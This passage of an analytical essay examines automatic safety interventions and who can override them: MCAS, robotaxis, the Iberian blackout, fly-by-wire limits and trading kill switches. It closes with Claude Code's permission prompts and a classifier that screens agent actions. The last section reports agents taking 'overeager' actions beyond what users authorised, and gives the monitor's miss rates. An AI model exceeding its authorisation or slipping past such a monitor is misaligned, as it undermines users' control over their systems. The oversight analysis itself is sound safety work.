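The pilots could interrupt MCAS and raise the nose again with a trim switch on the control column. But releasing the switch reset the software, according to the FAA. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot who reversed only 2 of those 2.5 degrees would leave the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down after each cycle, or 2.5 degrees after five cycles. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times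 before handing control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully offset MCAS's movements.

Boeing had expected pilots to recognise such a fault and deal with it quickly. According to Indonesian investigators quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed FAA guidance that assumes pilots respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. Three seconds was optimistic even for a simpler problem. When Landman's team surprised pilots with a stall, the pilots took about four seconds just to make a first control input.

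Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope with an unwanted activation also lowered the reliability required of MCAS. Boeing classed such an activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which American guidance allows about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is about once in a billion flight hours. The assumption therefore helped to justify a design that depended on one sensor.

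NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that when Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it simulated the stabiliser moving by itself but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A false angle of attack also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. HeraldNet's *Safety board* quotes Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, who said that nobody had evaluated this combination in the simulator. The test pilots therefore had a much clearer problem to diagnose than the Lion Air crew, whose manuals did not mention MCAS.

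Other failures contributed to the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and criticised the airline's maintenance and training. But on 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after a false angle-of-attack reading and repeated MCAS commands, killing all 157 people on board. A second crash with a different airline and crew makes it much harder to blame the first mainly on one airline's mistakes.

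The FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. Boeing changed all three:

- The flight computers now compare both sensors. MCAS does not use the readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. The 21-degree error on the Lion Air flight would easily have exceeded that limit.
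- MCAS can activate only once for each high angle of attack. It cannot activate again until the measured angle has returned to normal, whatever the pilot does with the trim switch.
- Boeing's *737 Updates* says that MCAS can never move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column.

A better trigger would have prevented the unwanted activations in both crashes. The pilots already had a form of veto: two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used these switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently restored power to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. The veto therefore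 worked only if the crew understood the fault early enough.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, and then stopped. Its automatic response would have been correct if it had stayed there, but its software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), as Fortune (2024) reports. She survived with severe injuries.

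Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because the software had inaccurate information about the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

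Better sensing would have helped, but so would a rule designed to work with poor sensing. Suppose that dragging a person causes 10,000 units of harm and leaving the car in a city lane for a few minutes causes 5. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that an undetected person is under the car is below 1 in 2,000. On a motorway, if staying put caused 100 units of harm, the limit would be 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but they show why the car should move only if it has strong evidence that nobody is underneath, not merely because it hasn't detected anyone.

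Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. The recall notice, which NHTSA quotes, describes the defect as a car pulling over after certain collisions "instead of remaining stationary". The update changed how the cars behaved after a collision, so the remedy was mainly a different safe state.

A remote employee could have looked through the cameras and kept the car where it was, but only if a rule had required the car to wait for approval before moving. Such a rule causes little disruption after a serious collision, because collisions are rare and one stopped car blocks one lane.

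Cruise's handling of the crash made the consequences worse. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024) reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

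### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

Getting a person's approval is harder when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them stopped in place with hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and drivers had to swerve around them.

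Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day, but requests rose sharply and a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The crossings show that the software could often handle the situation, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the cars that stalled.

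An overload can quickly produce long waits. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and 30 normally arrive. If a power cut doubles the arrivals to 60, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Cutting requests by a third or adding 50% more staff would stop the backlog growing. But a company that plans its staffing around ordinary days will not have the extra staff when every traffic light in a district fails at once.

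Stopping is reasonable for one car that can't determine whether to cross, but hundreds of stopped cars can block the streets, including for the people who would have to move them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of stalled robotaxis could hold up emergency crews. At a later city hearing, Waymo acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). City officials and Waymo agreed that first responders were having to move too many disabled robotaxis.

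During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then updated the software so that cars would cross unlit intersections "more decisively", and revised its emergency procedures and first-responder training. The update eases the bottleneck by sending fewer requests to remote employees, who will therefore catch fewer of the cars' mistakes. How much that matters depends on how often the employees' answers used to differ from the cars' choices.

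A better safe state would also have helped. An unsure car can wait before the intersection or at the kerb, where it blocks less traffic. It needs a fallback for when nobody answers, such as turning off the route and parking if no reply comes within 20 seconds. Human approval was part of the problem in this case, and another veto would have lengthened the queue.

### Disconnections that spread a blackout

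At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Thousands of separate devices protected individual power plants, transformers and rooftop solar panels. Many of them disconnected their equipment within about a minute, and each disconnection pushed the grid closer to collapse.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that excessive voltage caused the blackout, a first for a large blackout in Europe. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that voltage falls when equipment absorbs more reactive power and rises when it absorbs less. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power,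 but a lightly loaded one can produce it. Reactive power also travels poorly over long distances, so each region needs its own means of controlling voltage.

In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid went through two episodes in which voltage, frequency and power swung back and forth. To stop the swings, operators reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, the large coils that hold the voltage down. The swings stopped, but these measures also raised the voltage.

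Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so absorption fell with output regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a fall of about 500 megawatts (MW) in output removed roughly 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. The first big disconnection, near Granada, removed another 165 MVAr.

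| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
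| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

Suppose such a cascade starts with the voltage at 418 kilovolts (kV) and four plants set to disconnect at 419, 421, 423 and 425 kV. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 2.5 kV. A rise of 1 kV then disconnects the first plant, which takes the voltage to 421.5 kV and disconnects the second. The other two follow, and the voltage ends at 429 kV. If all four had been set to stay connected up to 435 kV, the original rise would have disconnected none of them.

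The upper voltage limit on Spain's main 400 kV grid was 435 kV, and plants should not have disconnected below it. Bialek notes that the voltage there stayed under the limit until 12:33:18, so the disconnections listed in the table before then all happened below it. At Granada, the voltage was only 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped. But some devices measured the voltage elsewhere. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that rapid changes on the 400 kV side caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side of the substations that connect many renewable plants, which triggered the plants' protection.

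Other devices had the wrong settings. At least ten trips did not comply with the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation, and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some plants disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. But the investigators could not establish the cause of most of the 928 MW of disconnections, partly because plant owners lacked fault records. It is therefore unclear how much of the cascade correct settings would have prevented.

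Even correct settings left little margin between the permitted voltage and disconnection. Spain allowed the voltage to rise to 435 kV, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kV and for some plants zero. In Portugal, where the upper limit was 420 kV and renewable plants helped to control the voltage, no plants disconnected until the Spanish grid was already collapsing.

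The automatic system that cut off customers also acted as its designers intended. It responds to falling frequency, which normally means that demand exceeds supply. This time the main problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek adds that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

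A human veto could not have stopped the cascade either. The Granada and Badajoz disconnections were only 19 seconds apart. About 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to switch the rest on by hand and ran out of time. Bialek notes that about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. According to Albustami and Taha, the final report concludes that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only fast automatic control could have limited the voltage.

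Better triggers would have helped, but changing the action itself matters more. Disconnecting protects a plant's own equipment but removes support from its neighbours. If the plant instead stays connected and absorbs more reactive power, it can protect both, within the limits of its equipment. POWER reports that the investigators' simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

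Owners have a reason to prefer early disconnection. If a plant stays connected too long, its owner pays for the damaged equipment, while a blackout harms millions of people who have no say in the settings. In terms of the earlier comparison, C is low for the owner and may be enormous for everyone else. This is a good argument for having the grid's rules set the limits, and for checking the settings, as the panel recommended according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

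Who is to blame is still disputed. EPRI, an American research institute, points to more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning, but two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for its review. Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both the grid operator and the big power companies in April 2026. Meanwhile, the rules have changed. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) reports that by May 2026, plants with a combined capacity of 14.5 gigawatts, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, were adjusting their reactive power to control the voltage.

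Protective disconnections can also spread a failure by overloading the rest of the grid. If three lines carry 100 MW each and can each safely carry 140 MW, losing one leaves the other two with 150 MW each. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes such a failure. A broken wire tripped a 400 kV line, and an unexpected loss of generation a couple of minutes later overloaded other parts of the grid. Overloaded lines usually take minutes to overheat, so operators have a better chance of rerouting power than they had in Spain.

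### Conditions for acting unasked

The redesigned MCAS needs two sensors to agree, but both can be wrong in the same way. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 climbing away from Bilbao pitched nose-down and lost about 4,000 feet. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at nearly the same angle, and the stall protection acted on their false readings. The crew recovered after switching off some of the computers that process the sensors' data. Comparing angle-of-attack readings with the aircraft's airspeed and weight can help expose this kind of common-cause failure.

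Designers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. With only two, the software usually cannot tell which is wrong. MCAS now switches off in that case, which is acceptable because, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the aircraft can fly without it. A reactor's protective system could not switch itself off when its sensors disagree.

An automatic intervention needs limits on both the size of each action and the number of times it can act, because its maximum effect is the product of the two. The original MCAS was limited to 2.5 degrees per activation, but it could activate any number of times and so drive the stabiliser to the end of its travel. A designer can cap the total at what the operator can counteract, as Boeing now has.

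That cap does not suit every system. Auto-GCAS has to pull up hard to be of any use, and a reactor trip that inserted the control rods only halfway might not stop the reaction. Where a small action cannot prevent the accident, the designer has to require better evidence before the system acts.

An operator's reversal of an intervention is also evidence that the intervention was mistaken. Suppose the software estimates a 50 per cent chance of a real hazard, and pilots reverse 90 per cent of mistaken interventions but only 10 per cent of correct ones. After one reversal, the chance of a real hazard falls to 10 per cent, and after a second independent one to about 1 per cent. In the original MCAS, the pilot's correction instead reset the system so that it could act again.

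This evidence is weaker if operators often resist correct interventions, as the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 did. If pilots reversed 60 per cent of correct interventions, one reversal would lower the chance of a real hazard only from 50 to 40 per cent. A layer that stopped intervening after a single reversal would then fail to protect many people who needed it. Boeing's rule does not rely on the pilot's judgement in either direction, because it allows another activation only after the sensor reading returns to normal. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the system cannot activate again.

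Before a machine stops, disconnects or pulls over, it should also compare the likely result with that of carrying on. The comparison has to use current conditions, since the same robotaxi should stay still with a person underneath it but clear the intersection when a traffic light fails. In both robotaxi cases, the software applied a reasonable response to an ordinary event in circumstances where that response did harm. If the machine cannot determine which situation it is in, it should choose the action whose worst plausible outcome is less severe.

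Designers must make the same comparison for many machines acting together. Albustami and Taha propose a method for calculating whether one disconnection or switching action in a power grid would push the voltage at other plants above their trip settings before other controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid, it identified every event that caused a further disconnection within that time. The method needs each plant's settings and measurements, or at least safe bounds on them, and the Iberian investigators had trouble obtaining such data even after the blackout. A robotaxi company has an easier task because it controls the software in all its cars and can simulate all of them reaching unlit traffic lights and requesting help at the same time.

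## Who has the last word once the machine has acted?

An operator may disagree with an automatic intervention once it has begun. The operator may be right, as the Lion Air pilots were when they fought MCAS, or wrong, as the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 was when he pulled against the stick pusher. Designers cannot know in advance whether the operator will be right, so they have to decide how hard the intervention should be to override.

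### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing both build fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers read the pilot's controls and move the control surfaces, but they made different choices about whether the pilot can override the computers. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the computers normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking too steeply or pulling more than 2.5 g, even with the stick fully back. Airbus has built these hard limits into all its later programmes.

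The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The pilot gets warnings and feels more resistance near a limit, but can push past it with enough force. Boeing's stated principle is that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane", according to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*. Airways notes that this lets the pilot take the aircraft beyond its design limits in an emergency.

According to Aviation Today (1999), Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots get the most out of the aircraft with less risk of overstressing it. A pilot in trouble can pull the stick all the way back at once, without judging how much is safe. The main argument for soft limits is that the aircraft can withstand more than the limit allows. With the usual 50 per cent safety factor, a structure designed for 2.5 g should survive about 3.75 g. An aircraft descending at 10 degrees and 200 metres per second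 loses about 41 metres of height while pulling out at 2.5 g, but only 23 metres at 3.75 g. A pilot about to hit a ridge would readily accept the risk of structural damage to save those 18 metres. At low speeds, the choice between hard and soft limits makes no difference to the pull-out, because the wing stalls before it can produce 2.5 g.

In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The recovery subjected it to about 5 g and damaged the tail, but everyone survived. Envelope protection with a 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery, but it might also have kept the aircraft from rolling over in the first place. Such cases are too rare to show whether more lives are saved by enforcing hard limits or by letting pilots exceed them.

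A hard limit also depends on working sensors. Airbus explains that after some malfunctions, the aircraft changes from "normal law" to "alternate law", and the pilot has to stay within the limits unaided. The pilot therefore has final authority when the instruments may be least reliable, as on Air France 447. Since 2020, Airbus has made more protections available in alternate law.

A fault that nobody notices can be worse. In November 2008, an A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water froze inside two of them, according to AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010). The crew, who were improvising the check procedures, did not realise that the sensors had jammed. They slowed down to test the stall protection, and it never activated.

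Hard limits can also restrict a pilot earlier than necessary. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an A320, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. Over the last 50 feet, he pulled back to soften the touchdown, but the computers reduced the effect of his input. The aircraft was still about 3.5 degrees below its maximum angle of attack, according to the accident report quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*. All 155 people on board survived, and the same protection had let the captain pull fully back without stalling. The NTSB recommended that Airbus operators teach pilots about this effect.

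### Did the aircraft refuse the pilot at Habsheim?

The best-known case of a hard limit being blamed for a crash is that of an Air France A320 at Habsheim, in eastern France, on 26 June 1988. The airline had received the plane two days earlier and was flying it over an air show with 130 passengers on board. According to the BEA's *Final Report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988*, the captain planned to pass at 100 feet and slow to the highest angle of attack the computers would allow. Instead he levelled off at about 30 feet, with the engines idling and a forest ahead. He applied full power, but about five seconds later the tail touched the trees. Three passengers died in the fire that followed.

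The captain blamed the aircraft, saying that the engines had not responded and the computers had stopped him from pulling up. There is strong evidence that the engines did respond. The flight recorders and the soundtrack of a spectator's film both showed them speeding up as their certification required. From idle, they needed four seconds to reach 67 per cent of their rated fan speed and another second to reach 83 per cent. The captain had usually practised the manoeuvre with the engines already well above idle, when thrust comes much sooner. Some critics later alleged that someone had tampered with the recorders, which Airbus disputed, but the film was a separate source.

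The computers did limit the captain's pull. Once the angle of attack reached 14.5 degrees, a protection that the crew could not switch off took over and kept the angle from exceeding 17.5 degrees. It was active for roughly the last four seconds. Harel sees Habsheim as a case of automation taking control too early.

The limit is much less likely to have caused the crash. The captain did not begin moving the stick fully back until three seconds after applying power, about two seconds before impact. The BEA calculated that an earlier or faster pull would have added drag and would not have cleared the trees unless he had also applied power earlier. The calculation did not directly test an A320 without the protection, but such an aircraft would have gained little so close to a stall. An extra tenth of a g for two seconds lifts an aircraft by about two metres, and raising the nose lowers the tail,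 which hit first.

The protections probably contributed in another way. The BEA thought they might have made the captain overconfident, and doubted that pilots would have planned such a slow, low pass in an older aircraft. The A320 also had an automatic function that applied full power at a high angle of attack, but the captain had planned to disable it for the display, and it did not work below 100 feet anyway.

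### Cancelling on purpose

Other designs let the operator cancel an intervention with an action that is unlikely to happen by accident. An F-16 pilot who knows the system is wrong can break off an Auto-GCAS recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick, which an unconscious pilot will not do.

UN rules on automatic emergency braking let the driver interrupt it with a "positive action" meant to show awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. But a driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake by mistake gives the system the same input as one who is deliberately accelerating out of danger.

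Harel proposes making the switch back to manual control fast but not easy, for example by requiring both hands. This would probably prevent the reflexive cancelling seen on British trains. It would not stop a deliberate mistake, such as that of the Purley driver, who removed and reinserted a key to clear the brakes. It would also work badly in an aircraft if the pilot needed one hand for the stick.

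Whether a harder release is better depends on how often the protective layer is right. Suppose operators with an easy release cancel 20 per cent of correct interventions and 95 per cent of wrong ones. With a two-handed release, they cancel 5 per cent of correct interventions and 70 per cent of wrong ones. Counting both correct interventions cancelled and wrong ones left running, the errors per 100 interventions are:

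| Correct interventions | Errors with easy release | Errors with two-handed release |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 of 100 | 9.5 | 22.5 |

These invented figures give both errors equal weight. They suggest that designers should make a layer hard to cancel only after making it accurate.

### Actions that must finish

In nuclear plants, IEEE 603 requires a reactor's protective action, once started, to run to completion. A half-finished sequence can leave the plant in a worse condition. For example, a pump may overheat if it starts but its valves stay shut. Stopping as soon as a reading returns to normal could also bring the danger back.

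The standard still permits operators to intervene deliberately. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water on purpose, so a rule against accidental interruption would not have stopped them. They needed a better test of when it was safe to cut back the water, which the regulator later introduced.

Letting an automatic action run to completion makes sense when the result is safe in almost any circumstances, as it usually is when a reactor inserts its control rods. It would be a bad rule for a robotaxi pulling over after a collision, because the car has to stop at once if it detects a person underneath.

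### A pause instead of a stop

The driver or operator may only need the machine to pause briefly. Herrmann calls the ability to make such temporary changes "intervenability" and ranks the changes in six levels by the mental effort they demand. With automatic parking, the easiest intervention is to pause the car while children pass. A driver who wants to keep the car off a tree's roots could take over the steering or tell the car to turn earlier than usual. The hardest level involves changing several connected processes at once.

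In every case the automation stays active in the background and later resumes. The interface has to show everyone affected when the change begins and ends, and keep a record of it. If truck drivers keep suspending the brake assistant at the same motorway entrance, the manufacturer would see from that record that the settings need changing. Herrmann also suggests that the system could end a pause early if it became dangerous, which would again give the machine the final decision.

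Automatic resumption suits a brake assistant because drivers forget to switch it back on, but it would be dangerous for a factory machine with a mechanic's arm inside. Maintenance workers therefore lock the power off with their own padlocks, and normally only the person who fitted a padlock may remove it. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and that laboratory tests are difficult because the situations are rare and hard to reproduce.

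### When the machine refuses a command

A machine can also disagree with its user by refusing to act. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should sometimes refuse an order, but must give its reasons and let the user override certain refusals. One example is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross the road as a driver runs a red light.

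| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger others or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to prove their authority and accept liability. The reasoning is that users may accept risks to themselves, but bystanders have not agreed to any.

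The scheme does not apply this reasoning consistently. Slavkovik and colleagues say the guide dog's owner should not be able to force it to cross, yet their table allows users to override refusals made for their own safety. They also class sending phishing emails as unethical, so a user could order it by accepting liability, even though the victims have not consented. Accepting liability does not protect the victims, though it may help to compensate them afterwards.

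The paper is a position paper, and its authors have not built or tested such a machine. None of its ten examples involves an order to stop. Refusing to cross a road leaves the owner safely on the pavement, but a machine that refuses to stop keeps doing whatever worried the operator.

### A driver's right to override

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, which left it unclear whether a car was allowed to brake or steer by itself. An amendment in force since March 2016 allows assistance systems that meet UN technical regulations, as well as other systems that the driver can override or switch off.

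A car's system can comply with this rule either by meeting the UN regulations or by allowing the driver to override the car. People often describe the rule as requiring an override in every case, but a system that meets the regulations needs one only if the regulations themselves require it.

A further amendment, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical regulations and national law. It applies only within the country whose law governs the system. The United States is not a party to the convention. Cars there that need little or no driver input mostly belong to specific services in a few cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

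### Who may restart it?

The person at the controls often has the strongest reason to get a stopped machine moving again. At Purley, the driver got the train moving within 52 seconds because earlier activations had seemed false. Even if nine in ten activations really are false, a driver who always resets the system may drive into the path of another train on the tenth. A signaller can see where the other trains are, so a short call gives the driver information that a more senior person without that view could not provide.

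Whoever authorises a restart should find out what caused the stop and whether the protective layer worked. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators discovered that the system had also failed three days earlier. Operators had triggered the manual shutdown so quickly that time that nobody noticed the failure, and the plant had restarted with the fault. The American regulator later told plants to analyse every unplanned shutdown and establish that a restart was safe.

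An inspection that finds no fault is weak evidence that a machine is safe to restart, because the machine may have been working normally when it hurt someone. The Davis station escalator passed its examination but caught another rider five months later.

When the fault may lie in a system's design, someone outside the company that built it should decide whether it returns to service. Boeing could not return the 737 MAX to service in the United States on its own. The FAA kept the plane grounded for 20 months, until the agency had approved the changes to MCAS and pilot training.

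### Who answers for the outcome?

Functions that intervene only in specific events leave the driver's role unchanged, according to the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, and automatic emergency braking is one of them. Automation that drives continuously does change that role. In 2018, the U.S. Department of Transportation said it would adapt its definitions of "driver" and "operator" so that they could include an automated system. A definition can settle which rules apply, but a person or company still has to answer for what the system does, because a computer cannot pay damages or go to prison.

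After the Habsheim crash, a French court convicted five people of involuntary manslaughter: the captain, the first officer, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club. The captain went to prison. The convictions are defensible if the official account is right, because these people planned, approved or flew the low pass. If the aircraft had blocked a command that would have saved it, its designers would have deserved much of the blame.

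A fair rule would hold people responsible for what they could still change. The designer of a hard limit should answer for the harm it does when it blocks a correct command. An operator who cancels a correct intervention should answer for that choice, but only if they had enough time and information to make it properly. A driver who gets half a second's notice before the car leaves its lane has neither. By the same test, the liability transfer that Slavkovik and colleagues propose would be unfair to a user who had to accept it in a hurry without understanding the danger.

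Applying such a rule requires a record of what the operator commanded, what the machine commanded and which command took effect. In the case of the F-16 student, the cockpit recording established who had pulled up the aircraft.

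## How are AI agents stopped, and what can stop them without a person?

The closest precedent for stopping an AI agent is how trading firms have tried to stop their trading software when it goes wrong. Long before AI agents existed, these firms let software buy and sell by itself, faster than any operator could follow.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, a technician at the American trading firm Knight Capital failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. When the market opened on 1 August, a disused function on that server became active again. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier code change had disconnected it from the count of completed trades. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades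 in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

No automatic control stopped the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Its main risk monitor displayed the firm's positions, but a person had to notice any problem. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which was not connected to anything that could block an order. Growing at their average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

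The staff also made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function then started on those servers too. Cutting off all the orders would not have required a correct diagnosis.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Exchanges later added kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and refuse new ones, either on request or when the firm's exposure passes a limit. Neither control reverses a completed trade. The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

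### Do market halts calm selling?

Exchanges can also stop everyone from trading. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, pauses again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. A pause gives traders time to check what is happening. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts and push prices towards the limit, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

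Some halts seem to have helped. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic system paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. In March 2020, the halt triggered by a 7 per cent fall took effect on four days. The index closed down more than 7 per cent on three of those days but never fell as much as 13 per cent, and an industry working group found no significant magnet effect.

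China had a much worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on the first trading day under the rule. Three days later it hit both again and closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so traders who still wanted to sell after the pause had a strong reason to hurry. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing built a model in which, as the market nears the limit, the prospect of a halt raises volatility and makes hitting the limit more likely.

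These few episodes suggest that a pause is safer when the next limit is far away, though nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. Many separate halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 automatic halts in individual American shares and funds made it hard for traders to price funds whose underlying shares were not trading.

### Asking before every action

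Many AI agents propose a command and run it only after the user approves it, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

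The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habit of British train drivers who cancel a warning horn by reflex, although testers who click quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it sells. The rate may differ in ordinary work, but the measured rate is low enough to make routine approval a poor safeguard.

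People look more closely at some requests than others. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are probably more about quality than safety, but they show that users do not approve everything. Asking users less often, and about larger decisions, may therefore produce better answers.

Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. As they gain experience, users seem to move from checking each action to intervening when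 something looks wrong, which works only while they are watching.

### Blocking an action without asking

Claude Code's new default, called auto mode, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate AI model that checks commands before they run. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval.

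The classifier uses a fast filter to flag anything doubtful, then a slower check to examine only what the filter flagged. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
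| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In a session with 500 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 42 and the full system about two. But the full system also lets more of the dangerous actions through, just as a reactor that trips only when two sensors agree is more likely to miss a real fault. Because the miss rate was measured on only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

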